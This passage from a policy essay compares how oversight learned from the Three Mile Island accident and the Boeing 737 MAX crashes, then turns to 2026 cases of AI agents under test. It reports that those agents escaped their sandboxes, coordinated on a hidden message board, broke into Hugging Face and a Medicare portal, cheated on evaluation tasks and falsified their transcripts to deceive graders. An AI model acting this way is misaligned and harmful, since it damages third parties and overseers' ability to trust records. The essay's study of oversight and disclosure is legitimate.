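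The commission attributed these faults to a belief, common among companies and regulators, that the plants were already safe enough. NRC had concentrated on large, sudden pipe breaks and paid much less attention to small leaks, which are more likely and whose outcomes depend more on what operators do. The commission doubted that NRC could keep plants acceptably safe without major changes, and it recommended replacing the agency's five commissioners with a single administrator. Carter kept the five commissioners but gave their chairman more power.

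The NRC required better training, clearer controls and more reliable valves and backup pumps. Companies had to tell it about significant events immediately, and it opened an operations centre staffed around the clock. It had begun placing inspectors at plants before the accident, and afterwards assigned at least two to every site. The accident also led France to improve its control rooms and operator training, and the International Atomic Energy Agency to launch its safety review teams in 1982, according to NucNet's *Three Mile Island Led to Sweeping and Permanent Changes*.

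All this supports the objection, but the reformers already had an agency with the authority to act. After the near-collapse of LTCM in 1998, investigators described the fund's faults just as clearly, but no agency had the authority to correct them. In 1979 the NRC already had a mandate, the power to close plants and a steady supply of reports from them. It was a weak regulator, but there was no governance vacuum, and the government could improve an agency instead of creating one.

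### The earlier warning at Davis-Besse

Almost the same thing had happened eighteen months before, on September 24, 1977, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. According to the NRC's *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1*, a false signal closed a feedwater valve, and one steam generator lost its water. The relief valve opened and closed nine times and then stuck open, partly because a relay was missing from its control circuit. Water escaped while the pressurizer level rose to its maximum. After about 25 minutes, an operator realized what had happened and closed the block valve.

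The Davis-Besse reactor was only six months old and running at 9% of full power, so its fuel gave off far less heat than the fuel at Three Mile Island, which was running near full power. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse that day, later defended the Three Mile Island crew in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*.

Two engineers at Babcock & Wilcox understood the danger and wrote memos about it. Joseph Kelly wrote his in November 1977. In February 1978, Bert Dunn urged the company to tell operators not to cut off emergency cooling too early. He warned that if the September 1977 event at Davis-Besse had happened at full power, it could well have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. Other departments had questions about the proposed instructions, and the company had still not sent the instructions to its customers when the Three Mile Island accident happened.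 In July 1979, newspapers reported that the company's analyses might have prevented the accident or made it much less serious. The NRC's staff addressed this claim in *B&W Analyses of the September 24, 1977 Accident at Davis-Besse*.

The NRC had also missed the lesson. It knew about the 1977 event, and one of its inspectors, James Creswell, had been raising concerns about the plant. He got a meeting with two commissioners only about a week before the accident.

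The near miss at Davis-Besse therefore showed most of what operators needed to know, but it led to almost no changes. One explanation is that people in charge take notice only when an incident is expensive. If so, incidents are a poor way to learn about any technology whose first expensive failure might also be a catastrophe. Another explanation is that nobody had the job of studying events at one plant and warning the others. The NRC filled this gap in oversight after the accident by setting up an office to analyse operating data. Both explanations are probably right, but a regulator could have fixed only the gap in oversight in advance.

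### Calculating risk from near misses

In 1978 a committee of outside experts advised the NRC to study events at the plants it regulated that might have led to accidents. The agency's Accident Sequence Precursor programme began the next summer, a few months after Three Mile Island. A precursor is an event that could be part of a chain of events leading to severe damage to a reactor core.

Analysts score each precursor by the conditional probability that it would have ended in core damage, given what had already gone wrong. To calculate it, they draw an event tree, which branches wherever a safety system or an operator could succeed or fail, and multiply the probabilities along each path to core damage.

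Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspectors discover that a backup pump has been broken for a month. The plant loses its main feedwater 1.2 times a year on average, so the chance of needing the pump in that month was about 0.1. Without the pump, a second backup fails one time in a hundred, and the operators then fail to find another solution one time in ten. The score is

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001

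If the plant had lost its feedwater during that month, the first factor would be 1 and the score would be 0.001. An accident that damaged the core would score 1.

To estimate the rate of core damage, analysts add up the scores and divide by the time over which they collected them:

rate = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / T

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores and T is the number of reactor-years, so ten reactors running for five years count as 50. The next table gives an invented record for 50 reactors over ten years.

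| Invented events in 500 reactor-years | Number | Score of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief valve sticks open after a loss of feedwater | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Outside power fails while an emergency generator is out of service | 5 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Backup pump out of order for a month | 500 | 0.0001 | 0.05 |
| All events | 506 | | 0.20 |

The estimated rate is 0.2 / 500 = 0.0004 per reactor-year, or one accident every fifty years in a fleet of this size. No accidents occurred in those ten years, so a regulator who counted only accidents could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about 0.006, which would allow one every three or four years. Near misses can therefore provide evidence about hazards that have not yet caused an accident.

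Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, applied the method to about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979. They examined 529 closely and counted 169 as precursors. They estimated the rate of severe core damage at between 1.7 × 10⁻³ and 4.5 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year, which implies an accident every two to six years in a fleet of 100 reactors. In 1975 the government's Reactor Safety Study had put the rate of core melts at about one in 20,000 reactor-years. NRC later acknowledged that the new estimate was controversial because it was so high.

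The estimate was also very uncertain. Three events contributed most of it: Three Mile Island, a loss of instruments at the Rancho Seco plant in California and a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Three Mile Island alone accounted for about half. William Cottrell, who directed the centre that produced the study, wrote in its preface that the estimate could be too low by a factor of two or three, or too high by a factor of ten to a hundred. Minarick and Kukielka also used the scores to rank the precursors, and picked out 52 as significant. Ranking is easier because an error that inflates every score equally does not change the order.

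*Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) reports a much lower estimate for 1980 and 1981, at 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. Some of the drop occurred because the Three Mile Island accident fell outside this period, but even half of the lowest figure for the 1970s is about five times the 1980–1981 estimate. Better equipment probably explains part of the remaining difference. However, two years is a short time to observe rare and dangerous events, and Sattison advises against inferring a longer trend from the programme's results because NRC kept changing how it chose and scored events.

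Davis-Besse is a more direct sign of improvement. In June 1985 the plant lost its feedwater again, an operator's mistake cut off the emergency supply, and the relief valve again failed to close properly. This time the crew closed the block valve, restored the emergency supply and used a high-pressure injection pump to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) gives the event a score of 0.01, higher than any since. The plant still had serious failures, but its operators dealt correctly with the kind of relief valve failure that had destroyed the reactor at Three Mile Island.

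The programme would not have worked without a regulator. Sattison points out that the law already required plants to report their failures, on-site inspectors could easily notice a missing report, and penalties were severe. Compliance was therefore almost complete. In 2024 plants filed 165 event reports, and analysts studied 24 of them as potential precursors, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025).

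Even complete reports are of limited use if analysts cannot model the events they describe. For 1990, analysts identified 28 precursors and set aside another 53 potentially significant events because they were impractical to analyse or there was too little information about them. An estimated rate may be low partly because of what the event trees leave out.

### Wildavsky and Perrow

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that people become safer mainly through trial and error. Nobody can list all the dangers of a new technology in advance. Requiring developers to prove it harmless before use would also prevent the discoveries that come from using it, including discoveries about safety. Wildavsky accepted that anticipation, or preventing particular dangers before they occur, works well when people know the dangers. When they do not, he preferred resilience,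 the ability to cope with surprises and recover from them. He also worried that adding safety devices to nuclear plants could make them harder to run and less safe.

Trial and error works only if people can see the errors and survive them. The accident at Three Mile Island met both conditions. The damage to the reactor was obvious, and most of the radioactive material stayed inside the containment building, a thick concrete shell that regulators had required long before the accident. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 had no comparable building. The two reactors differed in other ways too, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that earlier oversight was part of the reason Americans could learn from Three Mile Island without suffering greater harm.

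The sociologist Charles Perrow was much less hopeful. His *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of a paper he wrote for the Kemeny Commission. Perrow called a system complex if its parts can affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot quickly understand. He called it tightly coupled if one failure leads to the next with little time to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a problem in one department seldom stops the others, while a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Perrow argued that because a nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, small failures will sooner or later combine into an accident that nobody foresaw.

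Perrow called such accidents normal, even though they are rare, because they result from the system's design. In his view, extra safety devices also add parts that can interact in unexpected ways. Better management has limits too, because a system that is both complex and tightly coupled requires operators to improvise and to follow strict procedures. He concluded that society should abandon nuclear power. If he was right, an agency that inspects such systems will prevent less harm than its supporters hope and would need the power to ban them.

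The Davis-Besse incident weakens Perrow's main example, Three Mile Island. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued in 2001 that Three Mile Island was not a normal accident in Perrow's sense, because the companies involved had received warnings and could have acted on them. No US commercial reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island, although three reactors did at Fukushima in Japan after the 2011 tsunami. This record counts against the claim that oversight can do little, but Perrow's theory is hard to test because he did not say how often normal accidents should occur.

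Wildavsky's theory implies repairing the fault after an incident and carrying on, whereas Perrow's implies that the next accident will probably take a different path. The NRC's reforms partly reflected both views. The agency fixed the relief valves, but it also improved training, reporting and inspection, which help against failures that nobody has seen yet.

### Why the industry's self-regulation worked

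The Kemeny Commission had also told the nuclear industry to set and police its own safety standards. Before the end of 1979, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It sends teams of experts, many on loan from other plants, to inspect each plant about every two years. INPO grades the plants, and the chief executives learn each other's grades at a private meeting. It also accredits training programmes and circulates warnings from one plant to the rest, which nobody had done after Davis-Besse.

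The political scientist Joseph Rees studied INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the executives' belief that another meltdown anywhere could end the industry, so each company had a strong interest in how the others behaved. It also helped that there were only a few dozen companies. Most were regional monopolies that did not compete for customers, which made it easier to share information. Their mutual insurer required them to belong to INPO and considered INPO's grades when setting premiums.

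Pressure from other companies was not always enough. During the 1980s INPO repeatedly criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did little. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the company's board a harsh letter, and its top executives left in 1988. Rees considered the NRC's background power essential to INPO's influence.

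The chemical industry provides a comparison. After gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in the Indian city of Bhopal in 1984, US chemical companies adopted a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care, which at first had no outside inspections or penalties. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that, despite the disaster and the programme's good principles, its members were improving their environmental performance more slowly than other chemical companies.

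INPO's contribution is hard to measure because NRC was reforming the same plants at the same time. Even together, the two organizations could miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking acid had eaten a deep hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. NRC's staff had drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of 2001, but let its owner wait until February. NRC later gave the plant's condition a score of 0.006.

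### How far the comparison with AI holds

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The works on domestic safety regulation are fairly optimistic. Several recommend a single outside body with a clear mandate to audit developers or respond to incidents. Others propose requiring developers to show that certain risks stay below a preset limit, or defining in advance which events developers must report.

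Many of the same researchers also describe large differences between AI and nuclear technology. AI has uses throughout the economy, develops very quickly and consists of software, which is much harder to monitor than uranium. People also disagree more about its dangers than they did about those of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Hatz argues that the comparison is useful even where it doesn't hold, because we can learn from understanding why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is a good reason to study the nuclear case, but it doesn't show that the same institutions would work for AI.

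Reporting rules would probably be the easiest part to copy, while scoring the reports would be harder. A reactor design stays in use for decades, so analysts can learn how often each part fails, but developers replace their AI models every few months. AI researchers also have no standard event trees showing how a small failure leads to a catastrophe, and AI incident databases have no equivalent of the reactor-year. An AI regulator could still rank near misses roughly by how many safeguards failed and how much damage the remaining ones prevented.

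Frontier developers meet some of the conditions that helped INPO. The developers are few, and a disaster at one could bring strict regulation for all. But they compete for the same customers, so each has a reason to keep what it learns to itself. US law also gives no agency power over them comparable to the NRC's authority over reactor licences. The NRC used that authority at Peach Bottom when INPO's criticism had failed.

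## The Boeing 737 MAX crashes

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed less than five months apart, killing 346 people. Soon after the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) identified the software involved and estimated how many more crashes it might cause. The FAA had the power to ground the aircraft but let airlines keep flying it. This complicates the objection that incidents are more informative than arguments about missing oversight, because the first crash was very informative and the regulator still did not act in time to prevent the second.

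### Delegated certification

The FAA must certify a new aircraft design before airlines can carry passengers in it. Under delegated certification, it authorizes some of the manufacturer's own employees to check parts of the design on its behalf. Congress had encouraged this practice, according to *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021). A company's engineers know its designs better than any outsider, but the FAA has to trust them to report bad news about their employer.

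Some Boeing employees were authorized to represent the FAA. The fullest account of how this worked is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorized employees who responded felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee documented four instances in the MAX programme in which these employees failed to represent the FAA's interests, though not all four broke FAA rules.

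### How the FAA came to approve MCAS

Boeing developed the MAX to compete with a new Airbus model. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the aircraft was flying at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

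Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training, and Southwest had 200 aircraft on firm order. In June 2013 Boeing employees decided to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes of their meeting, calling it a new function might mean "a greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee authorized to act for the FAA agreed to the plan.

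In March 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful at low speeds. Hours later, it asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who approved the omission did not learn of the stronger version until after the first crash. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps. Boeing also did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if MCAS failed, so its hazard assessment still described the weaker version.

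Some people at Boeing had seen signs of danger. In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes pilots will respond within four seconds. At least four authorized employees knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2015 another authorized employee asked whether a single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS, and in 2016 one raised concerns about repeated activation.

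At this stage the governance vacuum was partial. The FAA had the mandate and power to reject the design but lacked the information it needed. This was partly its own fault, since the committee also found that FAA offices communicated poorly with each other and did not ask Boeing enough questions.

### The first crash and the FAA's response

On October 28, 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, told the crew how to cut electrical power to the part of the tail that MCAS was moving, and the plane landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but not the step that had saved the aircraft. The people who faced the same fault next did not learn how others had survived it, as had also happened after the 1977 incident at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant.

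The same aircraft took off again the next morning as Lion Air flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counter it. The aircraft crashed into the sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board.

On November 7 the FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots how to respond to this kind of failure. It had mentioned MCAS in a draft of the order but deleted the reference. Boeing described the system to airlines on November 10, after some asked about it. At a meeting with American Airlines pilots on November 27, a Boeing official predicted that a software fix would take about six weeks.

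In a risk analysis finished on December 3, the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have more than 15 further fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, killing over 2,900 people. According to ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing’s 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*, a Wall Street Journal review found that five other Boeing models had suffered roughly 15 fatal passenger accidents, from any cause, in three decades.

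The FAA expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019 and relied on pilots to cope until then. On March 10, 2019, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The aircraft crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX on March 13, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

### What the estimate implied

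A total for the whole life of the fleet does not show how dangerous the next few months will be. Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives that lifetime as about 45 years. Fifteen crashes spread evenly over 45 years would mean one every three years. The chance of at least one in the 132 days between the two crashes would then be

1 − exp(−(15/45) × (132/365)) = 11%

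The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure gives the lifetime as 30 years, which raises the figure to 17%.

An even spread is a poor assumption for a growing fleet. The FAA's estimate was for 4,800 aircraft, but airlines had only about 240 at the time of the first crash and 387 by the second. Most of the predicted crashes would therefore have come much later, when many more aircraft were flying. A better method is to calculate the risk per aircraft-year, meaning one aircraft in service for one year. Over 30 years, 4,800 aircraft would accumulate 144,000 aircraft-years. Between the two crashes, the fleet accumulated about 113. Using the FAA's unrounded estimate of 15.4 crashes, the expected number in that period is

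15.4 × 113 / 144,000 = 0.012

which corresponds to a chance of about 1%.

This helps explain why the FAA was willing to wait. Boeing expected about 560 aircraft to be in service before the fix was ready. If the fleet had reached that size by the end of July 2019, the chance of a crash between the FAA's analysis and the fix would have been about 3%.

That was still far above the usual standard for certified airliners. Peter DeFazio, chairman of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, gave the normal limit as 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, at a December 2019 hearing that appears in the committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). If each aircraft makes five flights a day, the FAA's estimate works out at about 60 in a billion per flight. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing's safety board also put the risk above one in a billion per flight.

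The estimate was probably also too low. The FAA assumed that only one crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly if MCAS activated wrongly, but two Lion Air crews had already faced the problem and one had failed. If the number of crashes is proportional to the share of crews that fail, the chance of a second crash within 132 days changes with that share as follows.

| Assumed share of crews that fail | Chance of a crash in 132 days |
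|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's assumption) | 1% |
| 1 in 10 | 11% |
| 1 in 2 | 45% |

Two cases are too few to establish a rate, and later crews had the FAA's instructions to help them. But the decision to keep the MAX flying depended heavily on a number the FAA had little evidence for.

### Was the cause a gap in oversight or a single fault?

On one interpretation, preventing the second crash required only an engineering solution. Matthew Kiefer, a member of an independent board that reviewed Boeing's repairs, described four software changes at the hearing. One makes the computer compare the two sensors' readings and disable the system that includes MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. Kiefer said this would prevent a single false reading from causing MCAS to push the nose down, as it had on both flights. If airlines had installed that change after the first crash, it would very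 probably have prevented the second.

However, the engineering change was not ready in March 2019. Boeing had already missed its six-week prediction, and the FAA did not let the MAX fly again until November 2020, partly because investigators had found other safety problems. The reliable way to protect passengers in the meantime was to ground the fleet, which airlines had little reason to do voluntarily while the FAA considered the aircraft safe. The change would have come too late for the passengers on the first flight that crashed, and protecting later passengers depended on a regulator willing to stop flights until the change was ready.

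The other reading is that a gap in oversight caused both crashes. This fits the first crash fairly well, because the FAA could have demanded a safer design if it had known how strong MCAS had become and that the system relied on one sensor. But Boeing made the design errors and withheld information. A repair firm in Florida had also rebuilt the faulty sensor on the Lion Air aircraft, and the FAA later revoked that firm's certificate. The committee concluded that the crashes "were not the result of a singular failure".

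Stephen Dickson, who took over the FAA after the second crash, denied that the certification system had failed, as Kerley, Kaji and Vann (2019) reported in *FAA chief tells lawmakers aircraft certification system 'is not broken'*. He told the hearing that accidents usually have several interacting causes, and that the FAA had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash when it made its estimate. The first point is reasonable, but the second is weak because Dickson later wrote to the committee that the FAA had already decided by the time of its November order that Boeing must change the design to address MCAS.

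After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA concluded that Boeing's work on MCAS had complied with regulations. If they were right, the rules had a gap, and enforcing them more strictly would not have been enough to prevent the first crash.

Missing oversight explains the second crash less well. By December 2018 the FAA had a mandate, the power to ground the aircraft and enough information to justify using it, so there was no governance vacuum in the full sense. That information may not have reached the right people, though. A review board in Seattle saw the risk analysis, but the committee could not establish which senior leaders knew about it. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, said a year later that he was unfamiliar with its details. In February 2019 he and other officials had described the Lion Air crash to two members of Congress as a "one-off".

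Like the Fed with mortgage lending before 2008, the FAA had the authority to prevent harm but did not use it in time.

### The 2020 reform

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. According to AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”*, the FAA must now directly approve the company employees who certify designs on its behalf, and appoint safety advisers to work with them. Manufacturers must comprehensively analyse the safety of design changes, which Boeing had not done when it strengthened MCAS. They must also adopt safety management systems, which are formal procedures for finding and reducing risks. Congress also ordered an independent review of Boeing's safety culture and its fitness to do work delegated by the FAA.

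The act also removed an instruction for the FAA to "delegate fully" certain functions to manufacturers, according to the notes to the US Code published by CustomsMobile. But it kept delegated certification. Most of these changes concern how the FAA approves a design, so they would have helped more before the first crash than between the two crashes.

The reform's new requirements greatly prolonged certification of the smallest version of the aircraft, the MAX 7, which the FAA approved only in August 2026, according to AFP's *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate* (2026). The FAA certified the largest version, the MAX 10, in October. That approval triggered further safety requirements for the whole MAX fleet, as Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*.

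The FAA has also become quicker to ground aircraft in at least one case. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a MAX 9 during an Alaska Airlines flight, and the FAA grounded similar aircraft the next day even though nobody had died. The accident showed that better design certification does not prevent mistakes in the factory. The FAA still let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for newly built MAX and 787 aircraft in July 2026, after an eight-month review (Walsh, 2026, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*).

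### Aviation's record of learning from incidents

Aviation is the standard example of an industry that learns from its failures. Investigators publish the causes of crashes, pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially, and regulators can order every airline to fix the same part. Dickson credited decades of work on data systems for the safety of American airspace. Crashes have also changed the regulator. The FAA once had a duty to promote the airline industry as well as supervise it, and DeFazio recalled at the hearing that Congress removed the duty to promote only after people died in the ValuJet crash of 1996.

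This kind of learning works best when engineers are likely to fix the problem before a second similar accident. That was not true of the MAX. Every aircraft had the same software, MCAS, which one faulty sensor could trigger, and airlines were adding more than 30 aircraft a month. Pilots were the last safeguard, but Boeing had not told them that MCAS existed. On more than 80% of the fleet, the warning meant to alert pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work. Boeing had known this since August 2017 but did not tell the FAA until after the Lion Air crash.

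Like aircraft of the same design, copies of an AI model have the same flaws, so a failure in one may be a warning about all of them. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it much faster than Boeing could repair an aircraft, but nobody can reliably withdraw every copy of a model that people have already downloaded. AI companies that hire their own auditors create a conflict of interest similar to Boeing's, but there is no agency like the FAA that could ground their products.

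## The AI agent break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other. Nobody told them to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not learn of the break-in until a week after Hugging Face shut them out. In the following weeks OpenAI disclosed further cases, and Anthropic, Meta and Google acknowledged similar ones.

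Engineers learned a great deal from these incidents, which supports the objection that incidents are more informative than arguments about missing oversight. But outsiders mostly learned what the companies chose to publish, often months later.

### How the attack came about

OpenAI runs much of its training and testing in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what a model can do to the outside world. Agents in some sandboxes could download software from an internal store with a limited internet connection. In May, agents that could not finish their training tasks started leaving each other notes in the store, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). By May 26, some had also used the store to reach the internet.

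The attack grew out of ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran the test with some of its usual safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. The agents mainly responsible ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public with more safeguards.

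Some of the test's tasks were impossible, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their improvised message board during the attack. Agents with no legitimate way to succeed looked for ways to cheat, and some guessed that Hugging Face held useful information about the test. Between July 11 and July 13, they got into its systems by exploiting flaws in its software and using passwords and keys that people had left exposed on the internet. They ran code on dozens of servers and copied four private collections of code. Hugging Face locked out the last agents on July 13, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*.

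The agents gained nothing by it. Most had already got the correct answers by cheating, but they expected an automatic grader to check how they had found them. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

### Who knew, and when

OpenAI employees saw warning signs before July. In late May, an internal team noticed that an agent was using the message board and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the message board. OpenAI acknowledged in a separate technical report that the staff on call had advised there was no need to stop the run.

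On July 4 the agents' activity overloaded the software store. The next day security staff found that somebody had taken it over with administrator powers. They took it offline, revoked the agents' access and closed the weaknesses they had found. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7, and by July 8 agents had set up a new message board.

According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. Yet two groups of employees had already seen the board. Similarly, before the Three Mile Island accident, engineers at Babcock & Wilcox understood the danger, but the company did not pass the warning on. In *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, Sabin (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on others.

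Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. It also told the police, though it did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attacker had reached its data.

OpenAI discovered its part in the attack after a July 19 alarm about a separate break-in. Agents in another test, running on a different model, had found keys left behind by earlier agents and used them to break into one of OpenAI's own computer clusters. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files. Hugging Face had meanwhile found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The companies connected the two cases on July 20, and OpenAI announced its part in the attack on July 21.

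This first announcement left out the order of events. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* summarized it as saying that OpenAI's security team had discovered the unusual activity, Hugging Face had detected and stopped it on its own systems, and the two teams had then got in touch. Readers could not tell that Hugging Face had stopped the attack six days before OpenAI's alarm. IT Pro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that, according to Reuters' sources, OpenAI had known nothing about the attack until Hugging Face published its post. The sources' account was closer to the timeline OpenAI released in August.

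OpenAI reacted quickly once it understood what had happened. On July 20 it blocked ExploitGym from running and initially cut off all outside network access from the research sandboxes. By July 25 it had stopped all use of the research model. It could have taken the first two steps on June 27 or July 5, before any agent had reached Hugging Face's servers in this attack.

On September 29 The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the attack to ask for more caution, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The two employees said that OpenAI added no further security measures. This account comes from the opening of the Times story, as reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging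 Face incident* (Marcus, 2026).

OpenAI's technical report concludes that the guardrails in its products would have recognized the agents' behaviour as unsafe. The company therefore had a suitable safeguard but was not using it in the tests. However, the emails do not prove that better monitoring would have prevented the attack.

### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, to investigate the agents' behaviour. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own report. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there.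 About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

The agents posted all this in about five days. A person reading one message every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need 24 working days to read it all. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the material, which they warned were often unreliable. Any regulator that wanted to watch such tests as they ran would face the same problem.

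The investigation also found that agents had learned to falsify their own records to hide their cheating from the grader. Some worked out how to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. About 7% of the transcripts investigators checked contained small falsifications of this kind. This matters for oversight because transcripts are investigators' main evidence, and the agents had an incentive to alter them even before any human investigator was looking.

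Wijk and colleagues disclosed the limits of their independence. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, June 26 to July 13, which excluded the first messages in May and the later break-in at OpenAI itself. Their task did not include examining how OpenAI had conducted its own investigation or checking the claims in OpenAI's report. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their text, although they said the text mentioned any removal important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

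They also worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and wrote that this worry had affected some of their judgement calls. They stood by their conclusions, and OpenAI gave them more than a thousand complete transcripts, which a company with much to hide would be unlikely to do. Still, unlike government inspectors at a nuclear plant, they had to consider whether companies would let outsiders back in.

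### The Medicare portal

The attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI to search its records for other cases. One was in Australia, where an agent assigned to research medical spending had broken into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records or personal information.

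The break-in took place on June 18, US time. In November, after a senator's request, a minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that show how slowly the news travelled. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's security team had recorded the case by August 12. On September 10, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. The agency's staff read the email about a day and a half later and confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office learned of the break-in nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

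OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account, but should have shared its early findings sooner (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June*, 2026). Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and said Altman had not mentioned the matter. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026).

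News of the break-in took 93 days to reach the prime minister's office. For up to 55 of those days, OpenAI had not found the break-in. For at least another 29, it knew but did not tell the agency. The news then took nine days to pass through the Australian government.

If companies had been required to report a break-in within three days of discovering it, the email would have been sent at least 26 days earlier. Such a rule would not have shortened the 55 days before the discovery. Only better monitoring by OpenAI, or by the agency whose website the agent had entered, could have done that. The government was responsible for the last nine days, because Services Australia did not contact OpenAI for details until September 22, although the email had offered a briefing.

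### Government websites and other developers

On September 25 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also used the websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the US Census Bureau in unexpected ways. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that the agents had read only public information and that OpenAI found no sign that they had broken into anything. OpenAI described the disclosure as a result of its own review, but Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, had found new details of the agents' activity on government websites and told the company about them.

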